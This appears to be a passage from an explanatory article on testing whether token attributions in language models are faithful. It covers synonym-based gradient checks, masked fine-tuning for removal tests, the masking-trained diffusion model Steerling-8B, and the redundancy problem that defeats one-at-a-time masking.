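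Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question and testing it directly. They prove that the gradient perfectly detects whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, but each word has a finite list of possible replacements. Trying 20 synonyms for "good" takes 20 forward passes and shows whether any of them changes the label. For a longer list, one can test a random sample, as in the estimates of stability rates described earlier.

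### Models that know what a missing token is

Removal tests would be easier to interpret if the model had learned to handle missing tokens. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes models on masked texts before testing explanations. The test then follows the same steps as Recursive ROAR but needs no retraining, and a separate check confirms that each masked text resembles the training data. Because the model stays fixed, the test also works on a single text.

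*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds masking into a model from the start. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens. In the basic form of this training, each token is masked with probability t. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a text of N tokens is equally likely to have any number of masks from 0 to N. The model is therefore trained both on texts with one token masked, as in a comprehensiveness test, and on texts with almost every token masked, as in a sufficiency test. A token's attribution is the fall in the output's logit when that token is masked.

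One standard for a faithful attribution is that it must predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Occlusion with a zero vector fails the second condition in an ordinary model. A gradient can fail the first when the change is as large as a token swap.

Large-scale tests have mostly measured how much performance a model loses by being interpretable, rather than whether its explanations are accurate. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the performance lost by adding an interpretable layer of concepts did not grow with scale. Several measures of interpretability improved with scale, but they assess how the model represents concepts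 such as "sports" and don't show that its token attributions become more faithful.

Most current language models predict the next token and are trained without masks, so testing them this way requires further training. Training a model on masks also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. When either of two words would be enough to support the prediction, masking one at a time gives both a score near zero. Masking the two together would reveal this, but a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs to try.
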